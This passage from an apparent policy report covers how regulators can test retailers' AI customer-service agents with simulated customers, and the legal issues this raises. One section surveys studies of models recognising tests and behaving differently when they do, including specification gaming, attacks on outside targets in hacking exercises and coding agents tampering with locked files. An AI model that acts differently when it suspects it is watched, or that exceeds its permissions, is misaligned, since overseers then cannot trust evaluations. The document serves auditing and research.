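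### How a shop can tell that a customer is a program

An auditor's program may be easier to recognise than a human mystery shopper. Many retailers already use bot detection against fraudsters, ticket touts and rivals who copy their prices. These systems can check a visitor's network, browser details, typing and clicking rhythm, and account and payment card history. Three hundred chats from one office would stand out on most of these. In the study of data brokers, CAPTCHAs and other security measures caused about a quarter of the browsing agent's failures, even though those sites were presumably not looking for auditors specifically.

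A simulated customer that is recognized can get worse treatment as well as better. A fraud filter may block its account as suspicious or require extra proof before a refund, which makes the agent look worse than it is. The auditor can check for either effect by having a colleague type the same script by hand from a similar account. If the agent stalls the colleague in 12 of 100 chats and the program in 2, something about the program is changing the result, and 2% is not a safe estimate of how often the agent stalls human customers.

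Shops and payment companies are also starting to adopt identity schemes for AI agents. In a typical scheme, an agent signs its requests with a cryptographic key so the shop can check who operates it. The shop can then admit a consumer's shopping assistant while keeping out a fraudster's bot. But an auditor who signs as the regulator reveals the test. If she doesn't sign, her program looks like an unknown bot and will stand out more as more legitimate agents sign.

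She could run the test through a commercial shopping assistant with thousands of other users, if its signature identifies only the company that makes it. She would have less control over what the customer says, and the company might notice. Alternatively, the schemes could issue regulators with credentials that look like anyone else's. Shops would then be a little less able to rely on a signature, which seems a fair price if only a few authorities can get such credentials and someone independent keeps a list of them. (Whether an authority may lawfully conceal itself in this way is a question for the next section.)

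### What recognition does to deterrence

Even a retailer that never meets an auditor may behave better because it might. If it weighs costs and benefits, testing deters it when

p(1 − r)F > g

Here p is the chance that the auditor tests it, r is the chance that it spots the auditor, F is the penalty and g is what it gains by breaking the rule. Idowu and colleagues similarly describe sanctions against collusion as a way to make colluding less rewarding than complying.

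Suppose stalling refunds earns a retailer $1 million, the penalty is $20 million and the auditor tests one retailer in ten. If the retailer never spots the test, the expected penalty is $2 million and stalling doesn't pay. If it spots the test 60% of the time, the expected penalty falls to $0.8 million and stalling pays. Deterrence fails once r, the probability that the retailer spots the test, reaches 50%.

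At r = 60%, the regulator could restore deterrence by raising the penalty above $25 million or by testing more than one retailer in eight. If it can run three times as many audits, it should usually test more retailers rather than retest the same ones. Auditing three times as many retailers once each raises the expected penalty to $2.4 million. Auditing the same retailers three times each, with unrelated accounts, raises it only to about $1.6 million, because the chance of spotting all three audits is 0.6³, or 22%. If the same clue reveals all three, the repeat audits don't raise the expected penalty at all.

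The formula assumes that a test catches every offender it reaches, but the 100-chat audit with a threshold of four failures caught only 74%. At that rate, the expected penalty is $1.48 million even if the retailer never spots the auditor, and deterrence fails once r exceeds about a third.

Deterrence depends on the retailer's own estimate of r. A retailer that wrongly believes it can spot auditors will keep stalling customers, and the auditor will catch it more often than it expects. An extra penalty for deceiving testers would also deter retailers, since employees have to build the deception and one of them may disclose it. If the chance of that is 5%, a $100 million penalty adds $5 million to the expected cost of the deception. In 2017, Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty in the United States, on top of other large payments.

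A retailer that doesn't know its agent stalls people isn't doing this arithmetic, and telling it about the fault helps.

### Tuning an agent to a published test

AI companies have a strong incentive to score well on public tests. Fortune (2026) describes "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning an evaluation under different conditions to get a higher score, as well known in the industry. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told the magazine that OpenAI's account of one internal test for its GPT-6 Astra model left out even the number of questions. An auditor who runs her own test does not have to rely on a vendor's account, but a vendor that has her scripts can still train its agent on them.

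If a test covers the whole duty, tuning an agent to pass it is compliance. A retailer that adjusts its agent until every customer who asks for a person gets one within 15 minutes has met California's standard. Tuning becomes a problem when the test covers only a sample of cases. Forty published scripts can't include every way of asking for a refund, and an agent tuned to them may do no better on requests worded differently.

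The auditor can measure this by writing a large set of scenarios, publishing a randomly chosen half and keeping the rest secret. Because the split is random, the two halves should be about equally hard before publication. If the agent later fails 1 of 150 published scenarios and 12 of 150 secret ones, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the published score overstates the agent's performance. Developers do something similar in their own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that for half the prompts in its tests of resistance to known jailbreaks, the company used an attacking model that had supplied none of the training data.

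Secret test scripts don't stay secret for long. Once the auditor uses one, it is in the retailer's chat logs, and a vendor that supplies several shops may see the same script in each shop's logs. The retailer or vendor still has to pick it out from thousands of ordinary complaints, which is much easier if the script is elaborate than if it is a routine chat about a kettle. The auditor should replace scripts regularly and avoid using the same new one at several shops with the same vendor. She should also reuse some old scripts so that she can tell whether an agent has improved.

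### What firms are entitled to know

Firms object that they can't meet a standard they haven't seen. This objection is reasonable where the rule involves judgement. If the auditor treats "a colleague will be in touch tomorrow" as a failure to offer an appointment, a retailer that reads the law differently should be told before it faces a penalty. Secrecy also makes flaws in a test harder to find. In the experiment on coding agents, two of the three models stopped tampering with locked files once they had a clear instruction, so the original scenario had partly measured confusion. Outsiders couldn't have noticed this if the scenario had been confidential.

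But the auditor can publish the standard without revealing the test, by disclosing the duty, the scoring rule, the tolerated failure rate and a few worked examples while withholding the scenarios, the accounts and the dates. Driving tests work in roughly this way, since candidates can read what counts as a fault but don't know what traffic they will meet. A retailer that objects even to this probably wants to prepare its agent for the test rather than for real customers.

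After the audit, the retailer should see the transcripts that count against it, so that it can argue that the simulated customer was unclear or the grader was wrong. The auditor can then no longer use those scenarios as secret tests. She can also publish other scenarios when she retires them, so that critics can find the flawed ones. The proposal to certify pricing agents in secret, changing test markets would need a similar arrangement, because otherwise a firm that failed couldn't show that the market was unrealistic.

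### How well models recognise tests

Even an honest retailer may run an agent whose model can tell a test from real use. In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts and asked which came from tests. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models and a newer set of 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. The rise from 0.83 to 0.89 doesn't measure progress because the two sets of transcripts differ. Companies have since released stronger models than any of the 12.

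In these experiments, researchers tell the model that some conversations are tests and ask it to identify them. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on how well the model recognises tests unprompted, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. They assume that the model answers honestly. They also found that a set of questions chosen for one model can make another look less aware of being tested than it is.

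Developers also look for unprompted signs of test awareness, usually in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra. The model's reasoning showed test awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, used scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour from Astra and found rates of 41.1% at one reasoning-effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because test awareness was so common and testing lasted only three days, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

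Anthropic also reads its models' internal activity. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 for awareness in 43% of the company's automated audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. A score of 6 is supposed to mean that awareness affected something the model did. cheema, who posts on the forum LessWrong, complains that Anthropic says little about whether awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is fair because readers can't correct a safety result for awareness without knowing the direction of the error.

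### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Some experiments suggest that models behave better when they recognise a test. When Anthropic altered the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its awareness of being tested, the model misbehaved more often in some tempting scenarios, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026).

Other studies find little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a gap in compliance of more than 1%. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, Astra had 53% fewer serious misbehaviour flags than its predecessor. The reduction was about 57% when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, so stated awareness doesn't explain the improvement.

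But stated awareness may be the wrong thing to measure. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six open models. A simple measure of each model's activations could separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 in the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to a test of honesty showed no sign of awareness, and the internal measure hardly predicted which answers would. The weak link is unsurprising given so few positive cases and such a crude measure. Even so, an auditor can't conclude that a model didn't recognise a test just because its reasoning doesn't mention one.

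*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a finding that adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested has at most a small effect on its answers. It also cites a finding that knowledge about tests picked up in training may make a model behave more safely even when the model makes no such remarks. If that is right, publishing a test could distort later results even when no vendor tunes to it, because the text may end up in the next model's training data.

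The effect can also go the other way, and a model may well be more careless when it thinks that nothing is at stake. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open models and found that outright refusals of harmful requests fell by 5.8 percentage points when the request was framed as hypothetical. Of 140 comparisons of different framings, 21 were statistically significant, where chance alone would produce about seven. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated hacking exercises, and the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs whose instructions did not mention internet access. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how far that influenced its behaviour.

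A model's behavior also seems to depend on what it thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) links compliance to whether a model thinks the test concerns its capabilities, and recommends reporting different beliefs about a test's purpose separately instead of adding them up. For example, a service agent might issue a refund immediately if it suspects a test of helpfulness, but ask for extra proof of purchase if it suspects a test of fraud controls.

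None of these studies involved a retailer's agent, and a complaint about a kettle has few of the cues found in a staged hacking exercise. The most encouraging evidence for an auditor comes from OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The company took real conversations, removed the last reply and had a new model write a replacement. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly 100% of traditional tests. A simulated customer has to write every message, so it will probably be recognised as a test somewhat more often than a replay, but continuation audits and wording from real chats should reduce the difference.

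An outsider can use public data to make a test more realistic. OpenAI repeated its exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with AI models. Its estimates of how often a model would misbehave were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. If the true rate were 1 in 100, a typical estimate might be 1 in 41 or 1 in 244. Such estimates are accurate enough for choosing which problems to test for, but not for deciding whether a retailer has exceeded a 1% limit.

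### Which remedies help against which problem

| Remedy | If the retailer looks out for auditors | If the retailer has tuned its agent to the test | If the model recognises tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random timing | Stops it behaving well only in an expected week | No help | No help |
| Ordinary-looking accounts | The main defence, but slow and costly | No help | Helps if the agent reads account histories |
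| Secret, changing scenarios | Helps if the old scripts have become recognisable | The main defence | Helps if the model met the old ones in training |
| Wording from real chats | Helps a little | Helps if the wording is new | Probably the main defence |
| Comparison with real customers' records | Can reveal the difference | Can reveal the difference | Can reveal the difference |

Random timing is the cheapest of these defenses and the easiest to overrate, because it prevents a retailer from hiring extra staff for the week of the audit, but software can watch for auditors all year. Test accounts that look ordinary are more effective, but they need purchases, addresses and some months of routine history, and each becomes less useful every time the regulator complains through it. A regulator might keep a few dozen of them, which would limit it to small tests of any one shop.

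Comparing test results with real customers' records is the only remedy that works without knowing how the test was gamed. Suppose the agent fails 3 of 300 simulated customers who ask to speak to a person, but the retailer's logs record 180 failures among 3,000 real customers who made the same request. If the agent also failed simulated customers at the real rate of 6%, only about one audit in 85,000 would find three or fewer failures.

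The gap may still have an innocent explanation. Real customers write less clearly than simulated ones, contact the shop at busier times and have more unusual orders. The auditor should compare similar requests made at similar hours, then send new simulated customers who use the real customers' words. If the gap disappears, her original simulated customers wrote too clearly. If it remains, she has good reason to ask the retailer how it decides which customers to transfer.

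A dishonest retailer could falsify its logs, but that is harder than treating a few testers well. The false records would have to agree with bank payments, telephone records and customers' memories, and more employees would have to know. A greater weakness of the comparison is that an auditor usually needs legal powers or the retailer's consent to see the logs. Without them, she can ask real customers to donate their chats, though those who do probably have more complaints than most.

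### Paying auditors for what they catch

If a regulator uses testing firms, the way it pays them can also undermine the tests. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) uses game theory to show how paying for each violation found can fail, even though it looks efficient. In its model, auditors choose whether to invest in good methods, which cost more than companies will pay, or to do cheap audits that detect nothing. AI companies see which kind of auditor they face before choosing how safely to behave, but the government can't tell the two apart.

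If auditors are rewarded only for finding violations, a good auditor who deters companies from violations earns nothing. She can't cover her costs, so she stops investing. Once only cheap auditors are left, companies go back to cutting corners. Bova et al. recommend paying auditors unless evidence emerges that they missed something they should have caught.

Suppose, for illustration, that a good audit costs $10,000 more than a careless one, the reward is $30,000, and companies break the rules only when their auditor is careless. If the government pays for each violation found, a good auditor finds none and loses $10,000, while a careless auditor breaks even. If the government instead pays every auditor but withholds the money from any auditor proven to have missed a violation, the good auditor earns $20,000. The careless auditor earns less than that on average only if the government discovers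 more than a third of her misses.

The scheme therefore requires a government that keeps checking the market itself, as Bova et al. acknowledge. They modelled companies racing to develop advanced AI, and a retailer may know much less than those companies about how good its auditor is. If a retailer can't tell good auditors from bad ones, it can't behave well only when a good one is testing it, so paying auditors per violation would do less damage. Such payment would still tempt auditors to write simulated customers so confusing that any agent would fail the test.

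A regulator could check whether auditors miss bad agents by building some that stall customers, mixing them in with the ordinary agents to be audited, and withholding payment from auditors who pass the planted ones. The auditors would then have their own reason to work out which agents were planted.

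## The law on posing as a customer

Anyone may ask a shop a question without saying why, but the law is less clear when an auditor uses a false name, buys goods she doesn't want and saves the replies as evidence. The rules depend mostly on who she works for. A public authority usually needs a legal power to test in secret and has to stay within it. A private auditor needs no special power but is still subject to the ordinary law on fraud, contracts and access to computers.

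### What EU consumer authorities may do

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/2394* sets minimum powers for national consumer authorities. Under Article 9, they must be able to make test purchases of goods or services, "where necessary, under a cover identity", to detect breaches and obtain evidence. They may also inspect, observe, study, disassemble or test what they buy.

This power applies only to breaches that cross borders, so if a Dutch retailer's agent stalls only Dutch customers, the Dutch authority has to rely on national law. National conditions for using a cover identity also differ. The law firm Hannes Snellman compared the Finnish and Swedish proposals for putting the power into effect and found that Finland's allowed a cover identity only when the trader would otherwise discover the test. Sweden's seemed slightly more permissive.

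The regulation covers conduct that is "likely to" harm consumers' collective interests, and harm includes potential harm, so the authority doesn't have to find a customer who lost money.

An authority can also instruct a "designated body", an organisation with a legitimate interest in stopping breaches, to run the test and gather evidence on its behalf. The other authorities involved must agree that this body would probably do the job at least as well as the authority itself. The member state must also have designated the body, so a university team can't acquire the power just by volunteering.

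### Whether a chat counts as a purchase

In the kettle test, the auditor buys a kettle, and the chat about the refund is arguably part of testing the service that came with it. But if she only asks the agent whether the kettle has a guarantee, she hasn't purchased anything. The authority could argue that her question was a step towards a purchase, or that an official needs no special power to ask what any visitor may ask. The second argument won't work in a country where officials need an explicit legal basis for anything covert. Buying something cheap before the chat would remove most of the doubt.

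The word "purchase" also limits the roles an auditor can play. It covers posing as a customer, but not as a supplier who haggles with the retailer's buying agent or a rival who opens a shop to see whether a pricing agent follows her prices. For those tests, an authority would need another power or the firm's cooperation.

A cover identity hides who the buyer is, but it doesn't obviously permit her to lie about the goods. If the kettle works and she says it doesn't, she is asking for money based on a false statement. An official who repays the money is unlikely to face a fraud charge, but her lie gives the retailer an easy way to discredit the test. A private auditor runs a bigger risk. Either can avoid lying by testing a right that doesn't depend on a fault. EU and UK law generally let people who buy goods online cancel within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so a buyer who writes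 that she wants to return the kettle is telling the truth.

### Acquiring a sample of an AI system

EU product law contains a separate power to obtain products covertly. Article 14 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) lets market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check whether products on sale meet EU rules, acquire samples, including under a cover identity, and inspect and reverse-engineer them. The AI Act extends the word "product" to the AI systems it covers and lets authorities use the sampling power remotely, according to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, which gives the Act's text as of July 2026.

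A sample of a physical product, such as a toaster, is simply one of the units sold, but it is less clear what counts as a sample of an agent that runs on a vendor's server. On a strict reading, the authority must hold something it can examine again, such as a copy of the software, and a transcript would not qualify because it only records what the software did. The better reading is probably that a chat with the agent counts. An authority has hardly any other way to sample a hosted agent remotely without alerting the firm, and sending inputs to a system to work out how it behaves is a common form of reverse engineering. It doesn't matter that the chat is free, because the 2019 regulation treats free supply in the course of business like a sale.

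A more serious limit is that the authority can use this power only to enforce the AI Act, which contains no rule about late refunds. The Act does require companies to design conversational AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious, and it bans some kinds of harmful manipulation. An authority could therefore use a simulated customer to ask an agent whether it is human, but would need consumer law to pursue a late refund.

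The Commission's AI Office now has the same sampling power over the systems it supervises, under a new article reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*. It may use this power before it opens a formal investigation, which is the best time for covert chats because it must notify the company when it opens one. It may also appoint outside experts and auditors. However, it can use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, so its transcripts probably couldn't be used in a consumer case about refunds.

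### Paying without revealing the payer

A legal power to buy under a false name is of little use if the payment reveals the buyer's real name. The Dutch finance minister complained to the European Commission about this problem in June 2024. *The power of authorities to use a cover identity* (Dutch Ministry of Finance, 2024) explains that rules against money laundering require payment companies to send accurate information about the payer along with the money, with no exception for consumer or market surveillance authorities. Dutch authorities therefore couldn't buy online without the seller learning who they were, and had similar trouble opening accounts that required bank details.

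They had looked into gift cards, anonymous credit cards, employees' own bank accounts and hiring other people to buy things, but none seemed to be a permanent solution. Commission officials had suggested giving inspectors false passports or identity cards. The minister considered this disproportionate and impractical, and asked for a change in the payment rules instead.

The problem is worse for a refund test than for an ordinary test purchase, because the money must go back to an account the retailer can link to the order. Even a prepaid card may not hide who is paying. An auditor testing a duty that doesn't involve money, such as the duty to say that an agent is an AI system, may be able to avoid the problem by using a chat window that requires no account.

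### Test purchases in Britain

British law is worded slightly more generously. A provision in 2008 regulations, *Power to make test purchases*, let enforcement authorities buy a product or "enter into an agreement to secure the provision of a product". Schedule 5 to the Consumer Rights Act 2015 now gives officers of the CMA, local trading standards services and other enforcers a power in much the same words. The power to enter into agreements helps with testing agents that sell subscriptions or book services, since the officer can make the agreement without waiting for delivery. But it still treats the officer as a buyer, and the wording doesn't mention a conversation that ends without a deal.

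Under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, a British authority normally gets authorisation before someone forms a relationship with another person to obtain information covertly. An ordinary test purchase is usually too brief to count as a relationship. A retailer's AI agent isn't a person, so a chat with it probably doesn't count either, however long it lasts. That could change if the agent hands the chat to a member of staff, particularly if the simulated customer keeps going back to the same employee.

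### BancorpSouth and Temu

American regulators have used covert testers to support a discrimination case. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices consumer lending, first did so in June 2016, according to Mattila's *CFPB Continues Use of ‘Mystery Shoppers’*. Together with the Department of Justice, it accused BancorpSouth, a Mississippi bank, of discriminating against minorities in mortgage lending. Black and white testers with similar finances had visited branches and asked about loans. In several cases, bank staff treated the Black tester worse, for example by giving information that would have limited her to a smaller loan.

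Besides the visits, the agencies had statistics on the bank's loans and a recording of a meeting where staff were told to reject minority applicants more quickly than others. BancorpSouth settled for $10.6 million. The tests showed how applicants were treated at the counter, but the recording was much better evidence of why. An auditor who found a similar gap in a lending agent's replies would want to see the agent's instructions for the same reason.

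Lenders may not always find out that a customer was a tester. Mattila quotes a lawyer, Molly Calkins, who told an industry conference in 2017 that the CFPB was still using mystery shoppers and that an investigation could end without any public action. She advised lenders to treat every customer as a possible investigator, which is roughly what a regulator would want them to do.

In its case against Temu, an online marketplace, the European Commission used mystery shopping to challenge the company's assessment of its own risks. The case falls under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. A mystery shopping exercise found that shoppers on Temu were very likely to come across products that broke EU rules, including baby toys and small electronics. In July 2025 the Commission announced its preliminary view that Temu had assessed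 this risk badly, relying on general information about the industry instead of details of its own marketplace. Temu then had the right to examine the Commission's file and reply before any final decision.

The shopping results in that exercise suggested how common illegal products were, and the Commission compared that with what Temu had written about the risk. It didn't have to show that Temu knew about a particular toy. Authorities could use simulated customers in a similar way. If a retailer's own assessment said that its agent almost never stalled people, and the agent stalled 30 of 300 simulated customers, the assessment would be evidence that the retailer hadn't examined the risk carefully.

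The Commission coordinates national authorities but can't yet enforce ordinary consumer law directly. On 11 November 2026 it proposed giving itself powers to investigate large cross-border cases and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). A parallel proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, would ensure access to human customer service. If the European Parliament and the member states agree to both, handovers from AI agents to human staff could become an obvious subject for EU-wide testing.

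### Whether a private tester can sue

A private auditor who finds a breach can publish the finding or take it to a regulator. To sue in an American federal court, she needs standing, which means the breach must have injured her in a way the court recognises.

The leading case on testers is *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982). Sylvia Coleman, who was Black, and Kent Willis, who was white, asked a Virginia property company about apartments that neither intended to rent. The company told Coleman several times that it had nothing available, but told Willis that it had vacancies. The Supreme Court held that Coleman could sue because the Fair Housing Act gave "any person" a right to truthful information about housing, and the company had injured her by lying, even if she had expected the lie. Willis couldn't sue on that ground because the company had told him the truth.

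The Court has since become stricter about standing. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), it held that a company's breach of a statute doesn't give a person standing to sue unless it caused them concrete harm. The Court could have reconsidered whether testers have standing in *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer* (2023). Laufer, a disabled woman, had sued hundreds of hotels over missing information on their websites without planning to stay at them. The Court dismissed the dispute as moot because she had dropped her cases. *Havens* therefore remains good law, but it may not extend to every consumer law.

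A tester's right to sue may not extend to a program. If a simulated customer that writes in Spanish waits longer than an otherwise identical one that writes in English, the agent hasn't injured the program. The auditor who wrote the program may speak only English, and so may not have been injured either. A Spanish speaker who typed the messages herself would have a better claim. A private group that might want to sue should therefore have human testers confirm any problem its software finds.

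### Fake accounts and computer-access law

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to go beyond the access one is allowed. Companies can also sue under it. Researchers long worried that creating a fake account could be a crime if a website's terms of service forbade it.

A group of researchers brought *Sandvig v. Barr* because they wanted to create fictitious job seekers and employers on hiring websites to test for discrimination. In 2020 a federal district court concluded that breaking a consumer website's terms doesn't by itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and dismissed the case because the researchers faced no real threat of prosecution. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but the Supreme Court also read the CFAA narrowly a year later. In *Van Buren v. United States*,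 a police sergeant had taken money to search a licence-plate database. The Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but left open whether a contract or policy can close the gate or only a technical barrier can.

In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy against prosecuting people merely for breaking a website's terms, and gave fictional accounts on hiring and housing sites as an example. The policy doesn't prevent a company from suing, and because terms of service are also contracts, a company can sue for breach even where the CFAA doesn't apply. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that LinkedIn probably couldn't use the CFAA to stop hiQ, a data company, from collecting public profiles. But a lower court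 later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly through fake accounts, and hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment against it.

A retailer whose terms ban automated tools could make the same kind of claim against an auditor. It might struggle to prove much loss from 300 chats about a kettle, but it could close her accounts at once, and she would lose the months of purchase history she had built up for the test.

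### What *Amazon v. Perplexity* changes

The newest dispute is about AI agents that shop. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser with an assistant that can act for its user on Amazon's website. Amazon told Perplexity to stop and then sued. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected from them. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on an earlier case against Power Ventures, a company that kept entering Facebook's systems with its users' permission after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

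The Ninth Circuit cancelled the order on 4 August. It reasoned that when someone sends the assistant to Amazon, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" (quoted in Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). The court found that Amazon's claim under California's computer-access law was also unlikely to succeed, for the same reasons (Eric Goldman's blog, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group, had joined civil liberties groups in urging the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of both laws (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*).

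The case isn't over. The appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), but Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the court something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The accusation could matter a great deal, because Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court decided a new question on the facts presented to it. Those facts included that the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site (opinion quoted by the AI lawsuit blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026).

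The ruling gives an auditor less protection than it gives Perplexity. If the user is the one who accesses the website, an auditor who runs her own simulated customer is the user and has to be authorised herself. She probably is authorised while she has an ordinary account that the retailer hasn't closed. Her position weakens if the retailer writes to her personally telling her to stop, since the Ninth Circuit found against Power Ventures after such a letter. Getting round a technical block would be riskier still. Perplexity's users were real customers shopping for themselves, so the ruling doesn't settle what happens when the customer is fictitious.

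A research group that asks volunteers to run its program from their own accounts looks more like Perplexity, because under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning the volunteers access the shop and the group only supplies the tool. The test also involves real people with purchase histories, but the volunteers have to accept the risk that the retailer will close their accounts.

### Proposals for a safe harbour

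Researchers have asked for a safe harbour, meaning a promise or law that protects them if they follow certain rules. In 2018 the Knight Institute asked Facebook to change its terms so that journalists and researchers could use temporary accounts and automated collection for public-interest work. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) made a broader proposal that AI companies promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and report flaws responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. To prevent abuse, someone independent of the company could decide who qualifies.

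Companies object that a thief can claim to be a researcher. The objection has merit, because a retailer sees the same suspicious pattern whether someone is testing its refund policy or trying to exploit it. Auditors would answer most of the objection by registering in advance with an independent body. The retailer would learn of the registration only if it tried to sue the auditor or close her accounts.

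Privacy is the more legitimate objection, but companies can misuse it. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political adverts with volunteers' help, citing its privacy obligations under an FTC order. The FTC's head of consumer protection replied that the order didn't prevent exceptions for good-faith research. A simulated customer raises fewer privacy concerns than a tool that collects other people's posts, because most of the details in the conversation are invented, though staff names and accidental disclosures still need protection.

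A firm can also withdraw a voluntary promise after an embarrassing result, and the firms that most need testing have the least reason to make one. A law would be better and could protect testers who register, limit their spending and the load they place on staff, repay what they receive, and show the firm their findings before publishing. It could reasonably exclude a firm's competitors, who could otherwise use an audit as cover for copying prices.

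### Turning a transcript into evidence

EU market surveillance authorities may use any information as evidence in an investigation, whatever its format, and an authority in one member state may use evidence from another without further formalities. They can therefore use an auditor's transcript, but the retailer can still argue that it is false, unrepresentative or misleading, even if the auditor obtained it lawfully.

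A digital fingerprint deposited with a third party shows that nobody has altered the file since, but not that the chat took place. The best confirmation is usually the retailer's own copy, so the auditor should record the order number and any conversation number, then ask for the matching log after the test. If the two copies agree, that settles whether the record is authentic. If the retailer has deleted its copy, the auditor can use bank records, emails and screen recordings instead.

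Telephone tests need more care because California generally requires everyone on a confidential call to consent to a recording. The law makes exceptions for some law enforcement work, but these don't cover a private auditor. Many businesses announce at the start that they may record the call, which helps her argue that nobody expected confidentiality, but she should get legal advice before relying on that argument.

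In court, an AI grader's verdict will probably draw more objections than the transcript itself. In 2025 a committee of the US federal judiciary published for comment a draft rule that would hold machine-generated evidence to the reliability standard for expert testimony when no expert witness presents it. An auditor can avoid most of these objections by using the grader to find relevant chats and then having a person read them and testify.

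Repeating a test has a different purpose in court than in statistics, because a single authentic transcript can prove that an agent once claimed to be human. Repetition helps the auditor answer a retailer who suggests that a network fault or an odd phrase caused the reply. It matters more when the law requires proof of a general practice or when the fine depends on how many people the agent misled. The auditor should repeat the test before she tells the retailer, because the agent may be different the next day.

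After that, the retailer must have a fair chance to reply. Under the EU's market surveillance rules, an authority has to state its exact grounds for a measure, and the company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the authority acts. In urgent cases the authority can act first and hear the company afterwards. To reply fairly in a case about a chat agent, the retailer needs the full conversation, including the parts where the agent behaved well, and the facts the auditor gave the simulated customer. The retailer can't check from selected quotations whether the simulated customer contradicted itself.

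### Did the tester provoke the breach?

A retailer may admit that its agent broke the rules but argue that the auditor induced the breach. Criminal courts have long dealt with this argument. In *Teixeira de Castro v. Portugal* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights found a trial unfair because undercover police had incited a man to supply heroin and nothing suggested that he would have done so otherwise. In England, the House of Lords asked in *R v Looseley* (2001) whether the police had done no more than offer an unexceptional opportunity to commit a crime.

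The English case *Nottingham City Council v Amin* is closer to mystery shopping. Plain-clothes police officers flagged down a taxi driver in an area where he had no licence to pick people up, and he took them where they asked to go. The court saw nothing unfair in using the officers' evidence, because they had behaved like ordinary passengers.

Most consumer enforcement isn't criminal, so a court would often treat provocation as a question of fairness or of how much weight to give the evidence. The taxi case is still a good guide. A customer who asks for a refund she is legally owed gives the agent an ordinary opportunity to obey or break the law. If an auditor spends forty messages persuading the agent that it is a character in a play and then gets it to promise a free kettle, the test has shown a weakness in the agent but hardly a breach of consumer law.

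Persistence is harder to judge, because real customers do ask four times, and some swear. The auditor can measure the effect of pressure by running the same scenario without it. Suppose the agent gives false information in 8 of 100 plain chats and 35 of 100 chats with an insistent customer. The auditor can use the first figure without facing the objection that her pressure caused the false answers. She can also use the second if she can show, from complaints or chat logs, that many real customers are that insistent.

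Some duties exist because people will try to provoke a breach. If a caller tricks an agent into revealing another customer's address, the retailer can't fairly object that the caller was dishonest, since its duty is to guard against dishonest callers. In a paired test, a complaint that the auditor provoked the agent is weak because both customers put the same pressure on it. The complaint is much stronger if the auditor plays a rival seller and repeatedly signals that she wants higher prices. She should at least show that the agent also keeps prices high with rivals that send no such signal.

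### Who answers for the agent

In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (9 March 2026), Britain's CMA tells businesses that they are as responsible for an AI agent's conduct as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and might have to compensate customers.

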